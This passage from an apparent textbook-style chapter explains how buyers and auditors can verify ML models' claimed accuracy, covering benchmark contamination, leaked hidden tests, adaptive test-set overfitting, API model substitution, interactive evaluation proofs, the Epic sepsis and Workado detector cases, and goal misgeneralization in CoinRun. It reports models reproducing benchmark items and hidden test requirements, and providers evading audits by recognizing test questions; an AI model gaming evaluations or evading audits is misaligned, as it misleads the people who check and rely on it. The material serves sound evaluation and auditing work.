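Sequential testing needs fewer examples on average because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the buyer wants to accept a model with a loss of 10 percent and reject one with a loss of 12 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. A test of fixed length needs about 2,600 examples. In Wald's sequential test, the buyer calculates after each example how many times more likely the results so far are if the loss is 12 percent than if it is 10 percent. The buyer rejects the model when this ratio rises above 19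 and accepts it when the ratio falls below 1/19. This takes about 1,300 examples on average if the true loss is 10 or 12 percent, and about 160 if it is 20 percent.

The buyer has to choose the stopping rule in advance. Someone who applies an ordinary 5 percent test at ten points during data collection, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19 percent chance of a false alarm.

### Examples the model has already seen

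All these calculations assume that the test examples had no influence on the model. Public benchmarks often violate this assumption because their questions and answers end up in training data, a problem known as contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base language models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test set that were not in its input. It reproduced 96.3 percent of the problems in HumanEval and their reference solutions, including a typo in one case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent.

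When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5 percent. The adjusted scores aren't estimates of true accuracy either, because a model might have solved a leaked problem without help, and it may have memorized others that it didn't write out.

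Contamination also affects coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. Every model that OpenAI tested for contamination, including two from other companies, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identifier alone, including the line numbers of the change.

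Hidden tests sometimes leak. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi-K3.1-Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. During normal work, the model stated apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

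To prevent this, the buyer draws the examples only after the seller has committed to the model, as in steps 1 and 2. The zero-knowledge protocol of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, follows this order and keeps the weights secret. It can also prove other measures, such as the difference in loss between two groups of people. The proof gives little assurance if the seller knows the test set before committing to the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) certified a model at over 99 percent accuracy on such a set, although its accuracy was below 30 percent on fresh samples from the same distribution.

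### Reusing a test set

A secret test set can also lose its value if the seller learns the scores and adapts to them. Suppose the buyer has 18,444 examples of a two-class task and reports the accuracy of every model the seller submits. Without seeing any of the test examples, the seller submits 1,000 models that each give a fixed random answer to every input. By chance, about half score slightly above 50 percent. The seller reverses the answers of the rest and combines all 1,000 models by majority vote. The combined model scores about 57 percent on the test set, and the buyer's interval runs from about 56 to 58 percent, but the model's accuracy on fresh examples is 50 percent.

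Reusing a test set does much less harm when the seller doesn't use earlier scores to choose or build later models. If the seller fixes all 1,000 models in advance, about 53,000 examples are enough to have 95 percent confidence that every model's measured accuracy is within 1 percentage point of its true accuracy. That guarantee doesn't cover the majority vote, because the seller built it from the scores. The buyer can allow unlimited trial submissions on an old test set, provided it keeps a fresh sample for the final model.

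### Wrong labels

If a fraction ν of the labels are wrong, the measured loss can be off by as much as ν, and drawing more examples doesn't reduce this error. ν can be high in benchmarks. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some of the automatic tests require a function name that isn't in the task description, so they reject correct solutions.

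OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3 percent of the public tasks. If only 70 percent are sound, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. This can happen when a test is too lenient, or when a model guesses or remembers an unstated requirement. Broken tasks can therefore make a pass rate too high or too low. Benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the research-level problems in FrontierMath, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of them.

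A buyer can test the labels the same way they test the model. If careful experts recheck 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the buyer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the labels are wrong.

### A different model behind the interface

Many buyers use a model over the internet without ever receiving its weights, so the model that answers today may not be the one somebody tested. The two can differ without any dishonesty. For example, OpenAI's first published FrontierMath score for o3 came from a prerelease version. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI later measured about 10 percent for o3, far below the first score, though the set of problems had also changed.

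Some resellers appear to substitute models deliberately. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official ones are unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited three of them. They used a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints (one model at one service), 11 failed. Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.8 percent of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's own interface, but only about 37 percent through the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it.

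A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so at random and at a constant rate, the buyer's accuracy test is still valid, because it measures the mixture the buyer gets. The test is not valid if the provider later changes the mixture or recognizes the test questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the latter, benchmark evasion, among the attacks an auditor has to expect.

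*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the returned text to check whether a provider answers some requests with a different model. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as the amount of randomness in word choice, shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method corrects for this and then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It never detected it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform.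 The method also requires the advertised model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

If the provider committed to its weights before the accuracy test, the proofs of inference described earlier rule out model substitution for every answer they cover. Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing an answer, so a user might request proofs only for a random sample of the answers already received. If 1 percent of the answers come from another model, a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the provider can't prove.

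### Letting the owner do most of the evaluating

Labelling thousands of outputs may take far more work than collecting the inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to the model's owner without trusting the owner. Its protocols check a claimed rate, such as "this model is wrong on 10 percent of inputs". They usually accept if the true rate is within a small distance of the claim and usually reject if it is beyond a larger distance. If the true rate falls between these two distances, they may accept or reject. The difference between the distances is the tolerance gap g.

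Suppose the auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within 0.5 points of it and reject the claim if the true rate is more than 2.5 points away, so g is 2 points.

1. The owner fixes the model. The auditor then draws about 88,000 inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner evaluates the model on every input and reports where it was right and where it was wrong.
3. The auditor rejects if the reported error rate is more than 1.5 points from the claim.
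4. The auditor picks about 740 of the inputs at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects if any result differs from the owner's report.

A false claim can pass step 3 only if more than 0.5 percent of the reports are false. The owner has to send all its reports before it knows which ones the auditor will check, so 740 checks will find at least one false report with about 97.5 percent probability. Including the risk of an unrepresentative sample, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 5 percent.

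An auditor working alone could settle the same question by evaluating 18,444 examples. With the owner's help, it draws nearly five times as many inputs but evaluates 25 times fewer. In general, the auditor draws on the order of 1/g² inputs and evaluates on the order of 1/g. PAC verifiers can use a similar method, label delegation, in which the prover labels the verifier's inputs, including some whose labels the verifier secretly knows.

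Couteau and colleagues prove that these rates of growth can't be improved in general. To show this for the number of inputs, they consider two populations whose error rates differ by 2g. A dishonest owner facing the worse population can send the same messages an honest owner would send for the better one. The auditor must then use its own sample to tell the two populations apart, and that sample needs on the order of 1/g² draws. Their explicit minimum is fewer than 100 inputs in the example above, so better constants may be able to reduce the 88,000. The bound doesn't apply near an error rate of zero, which is why 300 examples were enough for a model with a perfect score.

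The auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations, because an owner can misreport a fraction of about g of the results, and a smaller check would probably miss all of them. The auditor and owner together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, so the protocol moves the work to the owner but doesn't eliminate it.

The auditor can need only on the order of 1/g inputs if both sides use a program that generates test inputs from random numbers. A short random seed specifies the whole test set, and the auditor generates only the inputs that it checks. The seed can come from a public lottery held after the owner has fixed the model. The owner evaluates the model on the whole test set once, and any number of auditors can check the result with a few hundred evaluations each, as long as they keep their choice of inputs secret until the owner has reported. For 100 criteria fixed in advance,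 the test set only has to grow from about 88,000 inputs to 180,000.

But the result then applies to generated inputs. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 1 percentage point between the generator and the real population. A certified error rate is then at most 1 point further off for real inputs. For the error rate within a group that makes up 5 percent of the generated inputs, Couteau and colleagues' formula allows a discrepancy of up to 50 points. Their protocols don't check how realistic the generator is, and checking this may take a lot of real data.

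### When the auditor and the owner grade differently

In the protocol above, the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. That is too strict for questions on which honest graders disagree, such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a protocol that tolerates some mismatches.

If the owner's graders and the auditor's would disagree on up to 3 percent of answers, the rates of harmful answers they find can differ by up to 3 points in either direction. When the auditor's graders find 10 percent harmful, the owner's true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent. No protocol can check the owner's figure with a gap below 6 points, because the auditor's verdicts could be identical whether that figure is 7 or 13 percent.

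For larger gaps, the owner reports the total number of harmful answers in the auditor's sample, then splits it into totals for the two halves. The auditor picks one half at random, the owner splits that half's total the same way, and they continue until one answer remains, which the auditor grades. The auditor repeats this many times and measures how often its grade differs from the owner's. With a gap of 10 points, the grades differ at most about 3 percent of the time if the owner is honest and at least about 7 percent of the time if the claim is false, so the auditor can set the limit at 5 percent.

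With the constants in Couteau and colleagues' proof and 95 percent confidence, the protocol requires the auditor to grade about 8,200 answers. The auditor could reach the same verdict alone by grading about 4,600, using Hoeffding's inequality and allowing for the 3 points of disagreement. The protocol saves the auditor work only for gaps below about 5.6 points, which require graders who disagree on less than 2.8 percent of answers. If they disagree on 0.5 percent and the gap is 2 points, the auditor grades about 26,000 answers with the protocol instead of 74,000 alone. The protocol assumes the limit on disagreement, so the auditor needs separate evidence for it.

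### Fairness, calibration and robustness

Many other properties of a model are also rates or comparisons between rates, so the same tests apply to them. Couteau and colleagues work out several cases.

Group fairness compares how a model treats different groups. Statistical parity, for example, requires a lending model to approve the same share of applicants from groups A and B. The auditor can check this with four rates: for each group, the share of all applicants who belong to it, and the share who belong to it and are approved. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among applicants who would repay. Equalized odds also makes it among those who would not, and needs eight rates.

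The auditor needs to sample more applicants when one group is small. Measuring the difference between two approval rates to within 1 point takes about 88,000 people per group, by the same calculation as for the losses of two rival models. If group B makes up 5 percent of applicants, the auditor needs about 1.75 million applicants in all, unless it can sample from group B directly.

The auditor also has to decide how to measure unfairness. Approval rates of 1 and 2 percent differ by only 1 percentage point, but one group is twice as likely to get a loan. Even with equal approval rates, the model could approve creditworthy applicants in group A and random ones in group B.

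The auditor can also check calibration, described earlier for soft labels, by measuring rates. For the score 0.7, the auditor measures how often the model gives that score, and how often it gives that score and the event occurs. The second rate should be 70 percent of the first. If there are many possible scores, the auditor groups them into ranges, but errors within a range can cancel. A calibrated model can also be useless for telling cases apart, as with the seller's soft labels of 0.5 for every input.

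To test robustness, the auditor samples inputs, slightly alters each one, for example by adding random noise to a photograph, and counts how often the model's answer changes. This estimates the average failure rate for alterations chosen in that way. A rate of 0.1 percent may be good enough if the alterations come from a cheap camera, but it gives little protection against an attacker, who can try thousands of alterations and use the one that works. The test can miss that alteration, just as an accuracy test can miss inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

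## A sepsis predictor and an AI-text detector tested by outsiders

Hospitals and consumers have bought models based on accuracy figures that tests on other data did not reproduce. One of these models predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of hospital record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that Epic developed using records of 405,000 patient encounters. It recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

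Epic reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis predictor. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, so one minus the AUC is a kind of loss, measured on pairs of patients.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or about 7 percent. The AUC was 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error can't explain the difference from Epic's figures.

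At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. It was therefore wrong about 20.4 percent of hospitalizations, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have been wrong about 6.6 percent.

However, the plain error rate gives a missed case of sepsis the same weight as a false alarm, and no hospital would consider them equally bad. With these counts, the model is better than never raising an alert if a missed case is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A contract for such a model has to specify how many times worse a missed case is before anyone can determine the best achievable loss, because that ratio can change which model is best.

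Many of the 843 patients didn't need the alert, because clinicians had already given them antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, finding one such patient takes more than six hours of work, even if staff respond only to the first alert in each hospitalization.

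### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he doesn't call its analysis wrong. In PAC verification terms, the two sides had different task distributions because they labeled the same kind of patient differently.

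Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals need to do before deployment and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed.

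The objection about the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it did miss, and the 183 could only have fallen.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later study at the university, which used the model's scores for about 77,000 hospitalized adults to test how much it relied on clinicians' suspicions. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that clinicians had already begun to test for or treat sepsis, by which point a warning is of little use.

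Michigan's result was typical. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the sepsis model's first version and got an AUC of 0.65. The results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore can't rely on tests by the vendor or by another hospital. Epic's figure for its model of general deterioration was more accurate. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for that model, compared with 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

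### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression. Hospitals can tune it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC per hospital stay ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, about the same as or better than Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1.

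Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Even this large test can't show whether the model catches sepsis that clinicians miss entirely, because its definition of sepsis requires orders for antibiotics and a culture. A patient with sepsis whom no clinician treated counts as healthy, so a correct alert for that patient is recorded as a false alarm. The alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that the test then counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes it less likely that the alerts had a large effect on these orders. They did not study whether the model reduces deaths.

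The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2, without local tuning, in two ways on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The usual method takes one score per stay, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for all other patients. This gave an AUC of 0.86. The second method makes a prediction every hour, using the highest score of the past two hours to predict sepsis in the next eight. This gave an AUC of 0.62.

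The usual method overstates the model's performance because it discards false alerts that come long before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off an alert, since half of them left within 4.7 hours. Tuttle and colleagues counted about 6 false alerts for every true one by the usual method and 24 by the other. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell further to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

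Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model, but the calculation was also different, so the difference from 0.62 doesn't show how much tuning helps. A vendor could truthfully advertise either of the Boston figures, so a buyer has to specify how the AUC is calculated as well as the number.

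### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold the second product, a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy, including on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a 2025 case that the accuracy claim was false or unsubstantiated.

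According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a free model that someone else had built. Two Norwegian students, Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, had developed it for their bachelor's thesis and trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the students report an accuracy of 98.2 percent for abstracts. With the roughly 3,000 test samples they mention, the sampling error is about half a percentage point. The measurement was precise for abstracts, but Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

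The students had also tested the model on other kinds of text, and the FTC based its complaint on those published results. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it detected only 53.2 percent of the AI-generated texts. An FTC press release from April 2025 gives 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint that figure is the share of AI-generated texts the model detected.

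The difference matters to users. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them. Most of the model's errors were therefore AI texts it labeled human, which is bad for a marketer who wants to know whether an AI draft sounds robotic. For a teacher, if 5 percent of essays are AI-written and these rates apply, about 60 percent of the flagged essays would be the work of honest students.

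None of these figures measures how accurate the detector was for Workado's customers. The students had not trained the model on text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4, and Workado had not tested it on marketing copy. The published results show that the company had no basis for claiming 98 percent, but not what accuracy it could have claimed.

### The final order

The FTC commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the final order, dated August 21, 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claims when it makes them. The order lasts 20 years.

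Workado must also keep its evidence, including much of what an auditor would need to check accuracy. The required records include the test data, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, and the statistical analysis. The company must also keep any documents explaining why the test data suit the product's expected uses, which would have been hard to show for the 98.3 percent claim.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The agency declined, replying that the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's notice about the proposed order, describes a requirement that the company post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website, but the final order does not include it. The FTC can demand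 the records, but a customer who doubts a new claim may have to test the product without them.

### Would the best achievable loss have changed anything?

The FTC's case didn't depend on whether a better detector was possible. If 75 percent had been the best any detector could do, advertising 98 percent would still have been deceptive. If Workado had advertised 75 percent with good evidence, its accuracy claim would not have been false, even if a rival reached 99 percent.

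The students had published better detectors alongside the one that Workado used. One with the same architecture, trained on Wikipedia introductions, was 99.8 percent accurate at telling real introductions from AI-generated ones. So the architecture's best achievable loss on that kind of text is at most about 0.2 percent, apart from sampling error. Nobody had published a comparable figure for marketing copy. A company choosing a model for its product could still have learned from the Wikipedia result that training on the right kind of text was likely to improve accuracy. That is useful to a developer, who can train another model.

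A buyer usually wants to know only whether the product is better than what they have now. A hospital without a prediction tool relies on its clinicians' own judgement, so it can use the Michigan figures of 183 additional patients and 6,971 alerts to decide whether the alerts are worth the work. Proof that no model could do better wouldn't make the alerts more valuable.

A hospital that already has a warning system learns more from comparing it with a new model on its own patients than from an AUC measured elsewhere. Epic argued along these lines in 2021, according to MedCity News (2021), citing researchers at the University of Colorado's health system who had found its model more accurate than their existing early warning score. Such a comparison needs to cover timing as well as accuracy. The PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare* summarizes a study in which Epic's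 model had higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without sepsis) than three simple clinical scores. But two of those scores warned much sooner, after medians of 7 and 28 minutes, compared with 68 for Epic's model at a threshold of 8.

Knowing the best achievable loss would help a hospital decide whether to wait for a better model. If no model could rank patients much better than version 1 from the same records, the hospital could stop waiting and spend the money on more nurses. If it knew that an AUC of 0.9 was possible, it might keep the software, turn off the alerts and press Epic for a better model. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1. Version 2 has beaten it on the same patients, so they should consider switching even without knowing the theoretical limit.

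Version 2's success doesn't show that version 1 was poorly trained, however. The new model belongs to a different hypothesis class, and Epic also changed how it built the model. Version 1 may have been close to the best logistic regression for Epic's data and labels. Epic could have used one of Ngo and Kim's certificates to support that claim, at least for logistic loss. If Michigan had checked the certificate using Epic's billing-based labels, the certificate might have passed, and the hospital would have had good evidence that the model was near-optimal for the wrong task. If Michigan had used its own definition of sepsis, it would probably have found that the published averages didn't match its patients, which is the same mismatch that the accuracy check revealed with far less effort.

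### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is broader than the FTC's order, which binds one company. It requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

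Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require near-optimality. "Appropriate" depends on the purpose, so a system can meet the standard while a much better one is possible, and the best possible system can fall short of it. Under Article 8, compliance must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is the closest the Act comes to a comparison with other models. A regulator might use this clause against a provider that keeps selling a model long after better ones have become standard. But the state of the art consists of systems people already know about, and ResNet-50's accuracy in 2015 shows how far that can be from the best an architecture can do.

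The duty to declare metrics would help with a product like the sepsis model only if the declaration is detailed. A hospital can learn little from an AUC of 0.86 unless it knows how the provider defined sepsis, which scores counted, and whether the figure is per stay or per prediction.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first US state to do so, and the audits start in 2028. Neither a hospital's logistic regression nor a detector from a bachelor's thesis is a frontier model, so these audits would not have caught either claim.

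## Models with equal accuracy and different objectives

A certified accuracy is an average over the task distribution, so it only loosely limits the errors on a small group of inputs. Suppose a group makes up a fraction q of the task distribution and a model's loss is at most ε. The group contributes q times its own loss to the total, so the loss within the group is at most ε/q. If ε is 1 percent, the model may be wrong on up to a fifth of a group that makes up 5 percent of inputs, and on every member of a group that makes up 1 percent.

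Rarer inputs may not appear in the test at all. A sample of 18,444 examples is enough to measure accuracy to within one percentage point, but it contains on average only 0.018 inputs of a kind that occurs once in a million. A buyer would need about 3 million examples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A model that answers ten million requests a day receives about ten such inputs in that time.

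The same reasoning covers a change in the task distribution. Let P be the distribution in the test and Q the one in use, and suppose no labelled example is more than R times as likely under Q as under P. Each error then counts for at most R times as much as before, so

L_Q(h) ≤ R·L_P(h).

If R is 3, a model with a 2 percent loss in the test has at most a 6 percent loss in use. But if Q includes inputs that never occur under P, no finite R exists, and the test result does not limit the errors on those inputs. The model's behaviour on them depends on what it learned from its training data, and two models with the same accuracy can have learned different things.

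### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun, a simple video game, is the clearest example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. With enough training, agents learned to play almost optimally on all levels.

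In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

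On the training levels, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end. If the loss is the share of levels on which an agent misses the coin, both have the same loss, and no agent can do better than the best of either kind. A proof of near-optimality would therefore be equally valid for both. Shrinking ε to zero wouldn't distinguish them, because L(h) and the best achievable loss are both measured on levels where the two goals coincide.

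Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic rated positions just before the wall most highly.

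In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the choice came from the network and the training method. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

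Other researchers have reproduced the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour when the coin is in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin on 59.13 percent of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. According to the paper, the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, which would explain the remaining 3.63 points. Without the baseline, an auditor might think that the trained agent was pursuing the coin with mixed success.

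More varied training levels can fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. In the 2022 replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find them throughout the level. But the amount of variety needed isn't predictable. In a maze with cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

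The 2 percent mixture also makes the bound for shifted distributions usable. A level with a random coin is at most 50 times as likely in the random-coin test as in the mixture, so R is 50, and an agent that fails on 0.1 percent of levels in the mixture fails on at most 5 percent of random-coin levels. But a margin of 1 percentage point is too wide to rule out an agent that ignores the coin. If that agent picks up the coin in passing 55.5 percent of the time, it misses 44.5 percent of the random coins. This adds only 0.9 points to its loss on the mixture, so it could still pass as near-optimal. An auditor who scored the random-coin levels separately would notice the problem within a few dozen of them.

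### Fifty copies of one classifier

Supervised models have a similar problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One example in the paper is a standard epidemic model in which each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D.

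A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, so the two can't be distinguished from early case counts. Yet the epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once in the first case, and about 4.5 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

They then looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

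| Test images | ResNet-50, percent | BiT, percent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets typically differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary images and about 11 points on pixelated ones. Validation accuracy showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images, so a buyer couldn't use it to pick the robust copies. Although their validation accuracies are nearly the same, two of the ResNets disagree on average on 16 percent of the validation images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet photographs.

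Language models with nearly equal scores can rely on gender to very different degrees, which matters for fairness. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' judgements correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

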